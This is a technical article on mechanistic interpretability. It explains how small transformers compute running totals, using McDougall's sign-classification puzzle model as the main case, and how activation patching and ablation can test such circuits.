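In a real transformer, layer normalisation acts on the whole residual stream. If other entries hold the current token's embedding or the output of another head, they affect the standard deviation, so the scale factor again varies from position to position. Yang and colleagues avoid this with an extra matrix, not found in standard transformers, that selects the four entries before normalising them. Most implementations also add a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero, so very small vectors do not grow to full size. Layer normalisation can therefore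 help or hinder counting. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, a variant without it scored 100 per cent in every reported test of the grid-counting task.

The residual stream also carries the current token's embedding past the attention layer to the output. This direct path adds a contribution that depends only on x_i, so a simple model may base its answer on

a · x_i + s_i / i

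for some fixed number a. In the example, the total at position 4 is zero but the current number is +2, so a positive a pushes the answer towards "positive". For inputs from −3 to +3, one threshold must separate a zero total with a current number of +3 from a total of +1 with a current number of −3. That requires 3a < 1/i − 3a, or a < 1/(6i). At position 6 the limit is 1/36, and at position 100 it is 1/600.

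A direct path could also make up for a head that gives the current token too little weight, but only roughly. If the head leaves out the current token and outputs s_{i−1} / i, the missing part is x_i / i. The correct value of a is then 1/i, but the direct path has the same weights at every position. An MLP can remove an unwanted direct contribution. Yang and colleagues show how a few extra ReLU units subtract the incoming vector exactly, provided no normalisation step rescales it first.

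### Start tokens and causal masks in a trained model

In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to count the 1s inside each pair of square brackets. Each input was a sequence of 512 tokens containing 0s, 1s and four pairs of brackets. Each count is the difference between two prefix sums, although the model never had to output a running total.

The models had an encoder, which processed the sequence, and a decoder, which produced an answer for each of the four regions. The encoder and decoder each had one attention head. Golkar and colleagues left the MLP out of the decoder in their main experiments to make the results easier to interpret. They trained three models per configuration and scored the four regions separately.

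The best models were right nearly 100 per cent of the time. They all had a causal mask in the encoder, and models without one failed to learn the task. The mask matters because the region a 1 is in depends on the brackets before it. In the best model, the 1s attended only to earlier brackets. If a head gives these brackets equal weight, it computes the share that are opening brackets, which is 1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7 in the four regions and always 1/2 between regions. This running mean is enough to identify the region, so the model doesn't have to convert it to a total.

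In the decoder, the head attended to the 1s in the relevant region and to the start token. It needed the start token because a head that attends only to n identical 1s outputs the same vector for every n. When it also attends to a start token, the balance between the two depends on n. With equal weights, the 1s would have a combined share of n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one 1 and 10/11 for ten. Golkar and colleagues wrote the model's output as a formula with one term for the 1s and one for the start token, and it closely matched the actual output. The predicted distribution became wider as the count grew, as one would expect if each additional 1 changes the share less.

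Models trained without a start token could find a substitute. One solution used the closing brackets, which worked because every training sequence had four. It still worked on shorter sequences but failed when the number of regions fell to three. Another solution used the 0s, whose number stays close to half the sequence length. It worked with three regions but failed when the sequence length dropped from 512 to 300. All these solutions did well on sequences like those in training, so ordinary test accuracy could not distinguish them. In one model that had a start token and an MLP in the decoder, the head still used the closing brackets instead.

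Models with no position encoding reached the best accuracy, though training often failed to find a good solution for them. Rotary encodings, which rotate parts of the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, led to good solutions more reliably. The best rotary model relied mostly on the parts that rotate slowest, so it largely ignored position. Models with a learned vector for each absolute position did considerably worse, and their heads favoured particular places in the sequence although no place was special. With Alibi, which reduces attention to distant tokens, accuracy improved as the reduction became weaker and attention became more uniform.

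## What did a one-layer transformer trained on the task learn?

In November 2023, Callum McDougall, who writes teaching material on interpretability, released a small transformer that outputs the sign of the running total at every position, whereas the bracket-counting models of Golkar and colleagues never had to output a running total. McDougall set the model as a puzzle in *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (2023), a series that accompanies the first chapter of ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers. Earlier puzzles in the series covered addition, sorted lists and the first unique character in a sequence. In each one, solvers were given a trained network and had to work out its algorithm.

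### The model and its training

The running example 0, +1, −3, +2, +1, +1 comes from the puzzle post, McDougall's *Mech Interp Challenge* (2023). The post labels the three classes 0 (negative), 1 (zero) and 2 (positive).

The model has one attention layer with a single head, followed by one MLP layer. Its residual stream has 24 channels, meaning 24 numbers at each position.

No layer normalisation follows the MLP, so each logit is exactly the sum of contributions from the embedding, the head and the MLP, plus any constant bias. An analyst can therefore see what the head achieves without the MLP by leaving the MLP's contribution out of the logits.

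McDougall trained the model with Adam, a standard optimiser, and reduced the step size linearly during training. He also used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. A weight therefore stays large only if it keeps reducing the model's error, which probably explains a good deal about what the model learned.

Dan Wilhelm, whose analysis McDougall judged the best submission, reports that the trained model is 100 per cent accurate. A shortcut is unlikely to reach that score. If the inputs are integers drawn uniformly from −3 to +3, about 13 per cent of totals after 20 inputs are −1, 0 or +1, which is close enough to zero that missing one token could change the class.

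### How the head writes the running mean

According to the published solution, the head attends equally to every token up to the current one, so its output is the average of the OV circuit's outputs for those tokens.

A head in a 24-channel model could in principle write in many independent directions. In this model, the OV circuit is close to one-dimensional. For a token with the value s, it writes approximately s · u, where u is a fixed vector that the model learned in training. A token of +2 adds twice as much of u as a token of +1, and a token of −3 adds three times as much in the opposite direction. At position 3 of the example, the head outputs

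(0 · u + 1 · u − 3 · u) / 3 = −(2/3) · u

In general, the head outputs m · u, where m is the running mean. It therefore collects only one number from the prefix, stored as the distance along the direction u.

Wilhelm also examined the embedding table, which supplies the vectors that the head reads, and found that all 24 channels encode the token's sign and magnitude. If each channel were exactly proportional to the number, the embeddings of all the integers would lie on one line through the 24-dimensional space, and the OV circuit would only have to map this line onto u. A programmer would more likely have used one channel for the number and left the other 23 empty. *LLM Foundations*, Wilhelm's draft textbook, makes the point more generally with the example of a transformer that decodes a Caesar cipher, in which every letter of a text is moved forward by the same number of places. An embedding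 with one channel per letter makes the algorithm easy to follow, but nearly any other embedding can support the same algorithm, and training is likely to arrive at one that obscures it.

The cipher circuit also relies on uniform attention, which suits the task because a letter's frequency is itself an average. With one channel per letter, averaging the embeddings gives the frequency of each letter so far, and the unembedding compares these frequencies with those expected for each of the 26 possible shifts.

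Wilhelm proves that any attention block with equal weights reduces to a single linear map applied to the mean of its inputs. Let X be the matrix of embeddings, with one row per position, and A the matrix of attention weights. The value and output steps each multiply by a matrix, W_V or W_O, and add a bias, b_V or b_O. The head's output is

A · (X · W_V + b_V) · W_O + b_O = (A · X) · W_V · W_O + (b_V · W_O + b_O)

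The weights in each row of A add up to 1, so averaging leaves the value bias unchanged, and the value bias can be folded into the output bias. This leaves one matrix, W_V · W_O, and one constant vector. When the weights are equal, row i of A · X is the mean of the first i embeddings, so the contribution of any single token shrinks to a twentieth by position 20. The constant vector stays the same size at every position and can give one answer a fixed advantage over the others.

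A head can get the sign of the total right with unequal attention, so the QK and OV circuits need to be checked together. Suppose a head gives a token of −3 twice the weight of any other token but writes only −1.5 · u for it, instead of −3 · u. On the numbers 0, +1 and −3, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the output is (1/4 − 3/4) · u = −(1/2) · u. This is the total, −2, divided by 4 instead of 3. The extra attention and the reduced value cancel, so the output always has the sign of the total. Uneven attention would therefore not have ruled out a correct sum, and even attention produces one only if the OV circuit writes values in proportion to the numbers. In McDougall's model, the attention is even and the values are proportional.

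Without that kind of compensation, the attention has to be very even. For example, a sequence of ten +3s and ten −3s has a total of zero. If every +3 gets 1 per cent more than an equal share of attention and every −3 gets 1 per cent less, the head outputs 0.03 · u instead of zero. A total of +1 at position 20 should produce 0.05 · u, so the error is more than half the gap between neighbouring totals.

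### How the model turns the mean into an answer

The unembedding has one output direction for each class. In the trained model, the direction for "positive" closely aligns with u, and the direction for "negative" points the opposite way. A positive mean therefore raises the "positive" logit and lowers the "negative" one before the MLP adds its output.

The published solution reports an accuracy of more than 50 per cent for the model at this stage. That alone is a weak result, because always answering "positive" would be right on almost half of long sequences if positive and negative numbers are equally common, since a total of exactly zero is rare. A random guess among the three classes would be right a third of the time. The errors are more informative than the accuracy. Without the MLP, the model has trouble when the mean is close to zero, and usually answers "zero" there.

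The MLP corrects these cases. Six of its neurons do this work, according to the published solution:

| Neurons | Active when the mean is | Effect on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 4 | positive | raise "positive", lower "negative" |
| 2, 7 | negative | raise "negative", lower "positive" |

The response of these neurons changes sharply near a mean of zero, so even a small positive mean can lift "positive" above "zero". Four neurons handle positive means and only two handle negative ones, although the task treats the two signs alike. This split may be an accident of the random starting weights, since two neurons with larger weights can have the same effect as four. Testing this explanation would require a comparison with other training runs.

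For a small positive mean, "positive" competes mainly with "zero", because the "negative" logit has already fallen. Raising the "positive" logit therefore corrects the answer, while lowering the "negative" logit mostly makes the model more confident. An MLP could also lower the "zero" logit whenever the mean moves away from zero in either direction, which no linear function of the mean can do. The published solution doesn't mention any neurons that lower the "zero" logit this way.

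It also leaves open how the model handles the direct path from the current token's embedding to the output. For numbers from −3 to +3 and sequences of 20, that path's effect per unit must be less than 1/120 of the mean's, unless an MLP removes it. The model could meet this limit if the embedding line were almost perpendicular to the output directions. That would explain why the head writes along a new direction, u, instead of leaving the numbers on the line where the embedding put them. A few dot products between the model's weight vectors would show whether this is so. Wilhelm's analysis has an appendix on a circuit with skip connections, another name for such direct paths.

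### Two circuits without an MLP

Wilhelm built two circuits that classify running totals with attention alone. He made one by removing the MLP from a trained circuit by hand and rewiring what was left, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The other, which he designed himself, has only 38 weights, fewer than the 48 that a 24-channel embedding table needs to represent two tokens. Its loss is lower than that of McDougall's trained model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, averaged over many answers, so a lower loss means more confidence in the right answers.

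McDougall wrote that he would not have predicted Wilhelm's finding that a model can reach 100 per cent accuracy without an MLP, at a higher loss. He seems to mean the rewired circuit, since the 38-weight circuit has a lower loss than the original, according to Wilhelm's summary. The rewiring shows that the trained network's attention layer already provides enough information to classify every total correctly. The 38-weight design shows that the task can be done with very few weights, which would be true even if the trained model worked in an entirely different way.

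In *LLM Foundations*, Wilhelm defends building a circuit by hand as a test of understanding. He analyses a trained circuit, tries to reconstruct its weights from the principles he has found, and claims to understand it if the reconstruction gives similar output. The test catches vague explanations, because a mechanism with a missing step will not run. But it can't distinguish between mechanisms that give the same outputs, and a task with three possible answers allows many of these, such as the head with doubled attention and halved values. A successful reconstruction is therefore better evidence about the task than about the trained network, and the evidence that this network uses the running mean comes mainly from its weights.

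The case for this algorithm is still fairly strong. The attention patterns, the OV circuit, the output directions and the neuron plots fit together as one algorithm with no large gaps, and the errors without the MLP occur where the algorithm predicts them. But the published solution reports no experiment that changes only the amount of u at one position and checks whether the answer changes at the expected point. Removing the whole MLP also reveals little about the individual neurons. The four "positive" neurons may be partly redundant, so that any one of them could be removed without hurting performance.

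These findings all come from a single trained network. McDougall's puzzles inspired a newer series, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*. In its puzzles up to the 2026 summer break, solvers had to explain models that find the largest number in a list or count distinct symbols, so these puzzles don't provide a second example of a model that computes running totals.

### Why an unnecessary MLP is still useful

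The derivation below uses a simplified model to show how the MLP can reduce the loss even when it is unnecessary for accuracy. Its numbers do not come from McDougall's network.

Suppose the answer depends only on the running mean m, and the logits for negative, zero and positive are

(−a · m, b, a · m)

with a and b both positive. The number a measures how strongly the output responds to the mean. It is the dot product of u with the output direction for "positive". The number b is a constant advantage for "zero", which a bias can supply.

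"Zero" has the highest logit when |m| < b/a. If the total is zero, then m = 0 and the answer is right. The hardest nonzero totals are +1 and −1 at the last position, n, where the mean is only 1/n away from zero. The model gets these right if a/n > b, so perfect accuracy on sequences of up to n numbers requires

b/a < 1/n

For n = 20, the ratio b/a must be below 0.05. If it is 0.12 instead, the model makes no mistakes up to position 8, where the smallest nonzero mean is 0.125. At position 20, it answers "zero" for totals of ±1 and ±2, whose means are ±0.05 and ±0.1. With numbers drawn evenly from −3 to +3, this affects about 17 per cent of sequences. McDougall's model makes the same kind of errors without its MLP.

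Reducing b until b/a falls below 0.05 makes the circuit classify every total correctly without an MLP. The remaining difficulty is confidence. When the total is zero, the correct logit leads the others by b. When the total is +1 at position n, the correct logit leads the "zero" logit by a/n − b. Raising b increases the first margin and reduces the second, so the smaller margin is largest when the two are equal, at b = a/(2n). Both margins are then also a/(2n), which is a/40 for n = 20.

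The table gives the probability of the correct answer at position 20 for different values of a, with b set to a/40 each time.

| a | b | Total is 0 | Total is +1 | Total is +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 33.9% | 34.7% | 50.3% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 45.2% | 57.4% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 1 | 57.6% | 72.1% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 5 | 98.7% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Every row has perfect accuracy because the correct class always has the highest probability. But when the total is zero, the model in the first row gives "zero" a probability of only 33.9 per cent, and each of the other classes 33.0 per cent. The loss is therefore 1.08, almost as high as for a model that assigns one third to every class. In the last row, the loss for a zero total is 0.013.

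The same table accounts for both of Wilhelm's results. A trained circuit might have an attention path with a = 20 and b = 2.4, a ratio of 0.12, and rely on its MLP for the close cases. Removing the MLP and lowering b to 0.5 gives perfect accuracy but only the modest probabilities of the second row, so the loss is likely to be higher than before. A designer who is free to choose every weight can then multiply a and b by ten, which keeps the ratio and every answer the same but raises the probabilities to those of the last row. If a circuit of this kind gets every total right, its designer can bring the loss as close to zero as they like by scaling up the logits. A lower loss from 38 weights is therefore no sign that training failed, because McDougall's training procedure penalized large weights and a designer working by hand doesn't have to.

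The value of a needed for a confident prediction also grows with the length of the sequence. For a margin of 5, a has to be 10n, which is 200 for 20 numbers and 1,000 for 100. This requirement does not depend on the symmetric form of the logits. Whatever linear function of the mean the model uses, the gap between "positive" and "zero" has to rise from −5 at a mean of zero to +5 at a mean of 1/n, which is a slope of 10n.

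Neurons with ReLU have to produce the same slope near zero, so it isn't obvious why an MLP should help. One plausible reason is that it adds more stages of multiplication. Weight decay behaves roughly like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and the penalty is smaller when a large factor is the product of several moderate weights than when it is the product of a few large ones. Without the MLP, a number passes through four matrices on its way to the logits (the embedding, value, output and unembedding matrices). If each contributed a single weight, a slope of 200 would need four weights of about 3.8, whose squares add up to 57. The MLP adds two more matrices, so six weights of about 2.4 would give the same slope, and their squares add up to only 35.

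In this simple chain, the MLP is worthwhile only when the slope exceeds about 11. At smaller slopes, its two extra stages add more than they save. A real network has many weights in each matrix and needs separate neurons for positive and negative means, so the exact figures would differ.

If this explanation is right, the role of the MLP should depend on the training settings. Stronger weight decay should make an attention-only model less confident when totals are near zero, even if its answers stay correct. With very weak weight decay and enough training, a model without an MLP should approach the loss of a model with one. Longer training sequences should make the model rely more on its MLP, because they require a steeper slope. Testing these predictions requires training under different settings, and McDougall's single model was trained under only one, but the network is small enough that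 retraining it would take little compute.

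## How do patching and ablation show where the sum is computed?

The published account of McDougall's one-layer model is based mainly on its weights. Activation patching and ablation can test such an account on the running model, but there seems to be no published patching study of this one. The scores below for an averaging circuit are therefore hand-calculated predictions, and the measured results come from models trained on other tasks.

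### Three runs and one score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of the same model:

1. The researcher runs the model on a clean input and stores its activations.
2. The researcher runs it on a corrupted input, which resembles the clean one but has a different answer.
3. The researcher runs the corrupted input again, this time overwriting one activation with the stored clean one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

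If the answer moves back towards the clean one, the activation carries information about what differs between the two inputs. Repeating the third run for every component and position shows where that information is.

To measure the movement, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of the clean input's answer minus the logit of the corrupted input's answer. They rescale it as

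score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores below 0 or above 1 are possible.

The clean input is the running example 0, +1, −3, +2, +1, +1, and the corrupted input changes the second number from +1 to −2. The total falls from 2 to −1, so the correct answer changes from "positive" to "negative", and LD is the "positive" logit minus the "negative" logit. The two inputs need the same length so that every activation has a counterpart. A different length could also change the running mean without changing the total, since adding a 0 to the clean input would leave the total at 2 but lower the mean from 1/3 to 2/7.

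Denoising means putting clean activations into a corrupted run, and noising means putting a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the correct answer breaks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

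Denoising and noising can identify different components as important. Suppose a component C gives the right output only if A and B both carry the clean signal. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the output, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, denoising A alone restores the output, and noising A alone leaves it correct.

In an averaging head, swapping one token's contribution shifts the average by the same amount whichever run receives it, so the head behaves in neither of these ways. If the logits depend linearly on the average, denoising should restore the same share of LD that noising removes. A clear difference between the two shares would point to a nonlinear step, such as the MLP.

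### Predictions for a one-layer averaging circuit

In the simplified circuit from the previous section, a head writes the running mean m along a direction u, and the logits are −a · m for "negative", b for "zero" and a · m for "positive". LD is then 2a · m. Since a cancels in the score, the predictions depend only on the means.

The second pair has the same clean sequence but a corrupted sequence that changes every number, giving −1, −1, −2, +1, 0, −1, which sum to −4. The table shows the predicted denoising scores for the answer at position 6 when the researcher patches the whole residual stream at one position.

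| Position patched | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention, one number differs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Before attention, all numbers differ | 1/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| After attention, either pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When one number differs, patching has its effect at position 2 before attention and at position 6 after it. Any one-layer transformer would produce this pattern, so it is a useful check that the patching code works but not evidence of averaging. Before attention, the vector at position 2 contains only the token's embedding and its position, so patching it is the same as giving the model the clean sequence. After attention, nothing moves information between positions, so only the vector at position 6 can affect the answer there.

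The second row says more. Call the run that supplies the activation the donor. If the donor has the number x'_j at position j and the receiving run has x_j, the patch shifts the mean by

(x'_j − x_j) / n

For position 2, the shift is (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3 and the gap between the two means is 1, so the score is 1/3. Position 3 has a negative score because its clean number, −3, is lower than its corrupted number, −2. The six scores add up to 1, so their average is 1/6. For n numbers the average is 1/n, which is 0.01 in a sequence of 100. No position stands out, and a researcher looking for a few important tokens might conclude that the patching had failed.

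In an averaging circuit, the effect of patching several positions together should equal the sum of their separate effects, which is 1/3 for positions 1 to 3 of the example. Zhang and Nanda made a similar comparison across layers when they studied how GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, recalls facts. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers together gave a peak effect of 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. A ratio well above 1 in a running-total model would be evidence against a plain average with a linear readout.

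In a model with only one head, patching the head's whole output at position 6 is also bound to succeed when an earlier number differs, since the difference has no other route. Patches of less than the whole head can fail, and are therefore better tests:

- If the researcher patches only the attention pattern, the score should be 0, because an averaging head attends the same way to every sequence. Patching only the value vectors should give 1.
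- Patching only the part of the head's output that lies along u should give 1, and patching everything perpendicular to u should give 0.
- A donor with the same total and different numbers should change nothing. The sequence 3, 3, −1, −1, −1, −1 has no number in common with the clean sequence but also has a mean of 1/3.

If the model has an MLP, the head's output reaches the logits both directly and through the MLP. Patching the MLP's output alone should score less than 1, because the direct contribution is still corrupted. Adding the two scores would count the effect through the MLP twice, since the head's score of 1 already includes it.

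Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for this kind of question. It restricts a patch to a single route between two components. Here it would send the clean head output straight to the logits while the MLP still received the corrupted output. In McDougall's model the logits are a plain sum, so this score and the score for patching the MLP's output should add up to 1. Together, the two scores would show how much of the answer comes from the MLP.

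Changing the last number instead of an early one also changes the signal on the direct path from the current token's embedding. Patching the head's output then no longer restores everything, and the shortfall measures the direct path's effect. Under the limit derived earlier, a circuit with a linear readout can classify every total correctly only if the direct path's effect per unit is less than 1/(6n) of the mean's. The head's score in this test must then lie between 6/7 and 6/5. A score outside that range would mean that the MLP has to remove some of the direct contribution. The published analysis left open whether it does, and a single patch could be enough to find out.

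### Why zero ablation misleads on signed sums

Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that researchers do not agree on what should replace an ablated activation, and list studies that used added noise, zeros or other values. The usual objection to zeros and averages is that the network would never produce them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which describes a way to find circuits by patching connections one at a time, reports this objection and prefers values from a different input.

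When the running total is signed, replacing the head's output with zero has the opposite problem, because the head also outputs zero when the total is zero. The rest of the model receives a normal activation representing a total of zero and outputs "zero". Replacing the head's output with its average over a dataset has the same effect if positive and negative numbers are equally common, because the running means also average to zero.

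The next table shows the effect of these ablations on a circuit that would otherwise be perfect. The inputs are independent integers from −3 to +3, all equally likely, and the answer is the running total at position 20.

| Replacement for the head's output | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | sign of the total | 100% |
| Zero | always "zero" | 4.4% |
| Average over the dataset | always "zero" | 4.4% |
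| Value from another random sequence | sign of the other sequence's total | 45.9% |

A model that always answered "positive" would be right 47.8 per cent of the time. Resample ablation, which replaces the value with one from another sequence, lowers accuracy to roughly this level, as removing the information should. Zero ablation lowers accuracy far below this level because it supplies a specific wrong total on 95.6 per cent of sequences.

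On sequences whose total is zero, zero ablation instead understates the head's role. Every answer stays correct, so the head appears to play no part in recognising zeros, but resample ablation reduces accuracy on the same sequences to 4.4 per cent. If the test set contains equal numbers of negative, zero and positive totals, and the replacement values come from the same set, both methods give an overall accuracy of 33.3 per cent. Counting how often the ablated model gives each answer would still distinguish them.

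Using another dataset changes what the average represents, but the problem remains. If the inputs run from 0 to 6, the average output represents a mean of 3, which is a possible value. Any fixed amount of u represents some total. Resampling also supplies a possible total each time, but that total varies with the donor, so over many runs resampling favours an answer only to the extent that the answer is common.

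The replacement should come from the same position in the other sequence. With inputs from −3 to +3, the standard deviation of the running mean is 2 at position 1 but only 0.45 at position 20. A value from position 1 would often be larger than anything the later layers normally receive at position 20.

The choice of replacement also matters in trained networks. In Quirke and colleagues' five-digit addition model, resampling reduced accuracy more than substituting averages did, possibly because values from other inputs can contain conflicting information about carries, whereas averages are more neutral.

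Even a suitable ablation's results need to be compared with the right baseline. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers, then replaced either the attention output or the MLP output with zeros. Without attention, some models still did well on the overflow digit, which is 1 when the result reaches 1,000. Smithline and Mascioli warn that this doesn't necessarily mean the MLP computes the carry. Only seven of the thousand inputs, 993 to 999, cause an overflow, so a model that always writes 0 for that digit is right 99.3 per cent of the time.

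The same experiments show how ablation can miss a change inside a network. Smithline and Mascioli compared ordinary MLPs with MLPs split into four experts, of which each token uses only one. On a counting task, where the model reports how often each token occurs in a list of ten, removing the MLP left both versions near chance. Other measurements showed that attention carried more of the count in the version with experts, but the ablation could not reveal this because that version still needed its MLP.

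### Fixing the attention and moving along u

Two further interventions test the averaging account more directly. The first replaces the head's attention weights at position i with 1/i for every visible token and leaves the OV circuit unchanged. If the head computes a plain average, every answer should stay the same.

The previous section described a head that gives −3 twice the weight of other tokens but writes only half its value. For the sequence −3, +2, this head outputs

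(2/3) · (−1.5) + (1/3) · 2 = −1/3

which has the same sign as the total, −1. With equal weights the output becomes (−1.5 + 2)/2 = +1/4, and the answer changes to "positive". The intervention would therefore expose this head, although it gives correct answers in normal use.

Perfect accuracy with fixed attention would also imply that the OV circuit writes values almost proportional to the numbers. When the numbers total zero, as with three tokens of +1 and one of −3, the values that the head writes for them must nearly cancel, and only almost proportional values can do so for many such combinations at once. As in the tests for shortcuts, the test set should contain plenty of totals close to zero.

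For the second intervention, the researcher replaces the head's output with c · u, plus any constant the head always adds, and gradually raises c from −1 to 1. The answer should change from "negative" to "zero" when c is just below 0 and from "zero" to "positive" when c is just above 0. In a model that is correct on sequences of up to 20 numbers, both changes must happen within 0.05 of zero, because a total of ±1 at position 20 gives a mean of ±0.05.

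Repeating the sweep without the MLP would show what the MLP contributes. Since McDougall's model without its MLP usually answers "zero" when the mean is small, the band of "zero" answers should be wider than 0.05 on at least one side. If the four "positive" neurons together produce a steeper response than the two "negative" ones, the logits should change faster on the positive side.

The same sweep would look different in a model trained on another version of the task. With inputs of 0 and 1, a parity model at position 6 should switch between "even" and "odd" six times as c goes from 0 to 1. A model that outputs the exact total should also change its answer six times, but to a new number each time.

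Quirke and colleagues ran a similar sweep on their addition models, gradually moving the carry signal that enters the last stage of the computation from one value to the other. The output followed a step function, as expected if the network treats the carry as a yes-or-no quantity. They found this in addition models of five different sizes and in models that do both addition and subtraction. This is the closest measured result to the prediction for a running total, though a sign model needs two steps because it has to separate three answers rather than two carry values.

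### How the choice of input and metric changes the result

Patching traces only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences when looking for a circuit and a wide range of differences when confirming one. For a running total, changing one early number is a good first experiment. A later check should vary all the numbers, the sequence length and the current token.

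Some studies corrupt an input by adding random noise to a token's embedding. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the token for a similar one. They used a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The answer is "Mary", and a group of attention heads near the end of the model attends to that name and copies it.

In clean runs, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name on average. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the outputs of the earlier heads that direct this attention. This recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). They suggest that noise disrupts the mechanism itself as well as removing the information.

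Adding noise to the embedding for +1 causes another problem in the running-total task, because the noisy embedding may not correspond to any integer. The corrupted sequence then has no definite total, so there is no correct answer to use in LD. Replacing +1 with −2 avoids this problem.

Patching results also depend on which token is changed. Zhang and Nanda found one of the three heads that copy the answer when they changed only the second mention of the repeated name, but found all three with almost every variant of the method when they changed the earlier names instead. For a running total, researchers can similarly change an early number, whose effect must pass through attention, or the last number, whose effect can also take the direct path.

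The choice of metric can hide effects. In the pair where every number differs, the corrupted total is −4. If one position is patched before attention, the total becomes −3, −2, −5, −3, −3 or −2, depending on the position. All of these are negative, so every position scores zero on accuracy, although each one contributes to the sum. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that discrete metrics in general miss contributions too small to cross a threshold, and may attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to cross it.

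Probabilities can hide negative effects. Patching position 3 lowers the total from −4 to −5, but in a confident model the probability of "positive" is already close to zero at −4, so it can hardly fall further. Zhang and Nanda had this problem with two heads in GPT-2 small that make the correct name less likely. The corrupted input had already reduced that name's probability to 0.03, so either head could lower it by at most 0.03. They detected only one of the heads using probability, but both using the logit difference.

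The logit difference has its own weakness. In the first example, LD is 2a/3 for the clean input and −a/3 for the corrupted one. If a faulty patch deletes the head's output from the corrupted run, LD becomes 0, and the score is

(0 + a/3) / a = 1/3

The patch has restored no information about the clean sequence, yet it appears to restore a third of the result. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this problem. The corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, so damage that brings the two logits closer together raises the logit difference (LD). They advise checking the two logits separately. In the sign task, researchers also need to check the "zero" logit, because the difference between "positive" and "negative" doesn't show whether "zero" is higher than both.

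### Can a patch along one direction mislead?

Patching only the part of an activation that lies along u is more precise than patching the whole head, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. Its simplest example is a network that copies a number x from input to output. The network has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit does the copying, since the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero.

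If the network processes 2 and the donor run processes −1, patching the third unit changes the output to −1, as expected. Patching along a direction that mixes the first two units equally has the same effect. The first unit differs by −3 between the runs, and the patch adds half of this difference to each of the first two units, which changes the hidden values from (2, 0, 2) to (0.5, −1.5, 2). The output is then 2 · (−1.5) + 2 = −1. The patch takes information from the first unit, which has no influence on the output, and passes it on through the second, which is normally inactive.

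Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the task with the two names. They used optimisation to find a direction in one MLP layer that appeared to encode which name came first. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent. Patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the correct answer. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

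For comparison, they looked for a direction in the residual stream at a point where earlier work had shown that position information passes through. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse the model's preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the main heads reading this information cannot detect, the reduction was still 127.5 per cent. Patching the whole residual stream at that point gave a reduction of 123.6 per cent.

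Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling the MLP result an illusion. They applied the same test to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees does the copying. Removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output cut the patch's effect by 80 per cent, so the test would reject a correct explanation. The patches in GPT-2's MLP layers changed at most 4.2 per cent of the model's answers, which they regard as a failure to find any structure.

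The objection shows that the test can give false positives, so a large drop after removing the disconnected part is not conclusive on its own. The results for the whole layer and for random weights are harder to dismiss. If a layer normally carries the information, patching all of it should have at least some of the effect of patching one direction.

In McDougall's model, the direction u is less exposed to this problem because Wilhelm derives it from the weights rather than searching for a direction that changes the answer. Patching along u can also be compared with patching the whole head. When an early number differs, patching the whole head must score 1, so patching along u should score close to 1. The risk is greater for a direction found by optimisation among the MLP's hidden neurons. Such a direction might change the sign of the answer even if the model doesn't normally use it to determine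 the sign.

### Redundant components and negative controls

Patching can also miss components that matter. In larger models, a later head sometimes takes over when a researcher ablates an earlier one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups make up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation would show only about 30% of the original head's contribution. A model with only one attention head has no other head to take over, but its MLP neurons may be redundant. If any three of the four "positive" neurons are enough, ablating them one at a time will make all four look unnecessary. Ablating them together would show whether the model needs the group.

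Quirke and colleagues measured a clear case of this in a model that adds and subtracts six-digit numbers. Three heads in its last layer pass the borrow from one digit to the next. Patching all three together changed the affected digit every time, while patching any one alone had almost no effect. The researchers had earlier tested components one by one and left these heads out of their explanation of subtraction. When they kept only the components in that explanation, the model retained about half its accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer and 37 per cent on those with a negative one. Putting back about ten components raised the figure to at least 94 per cent. When they put back randomly chosen components instead, accuracy improved little until they had added about 80.

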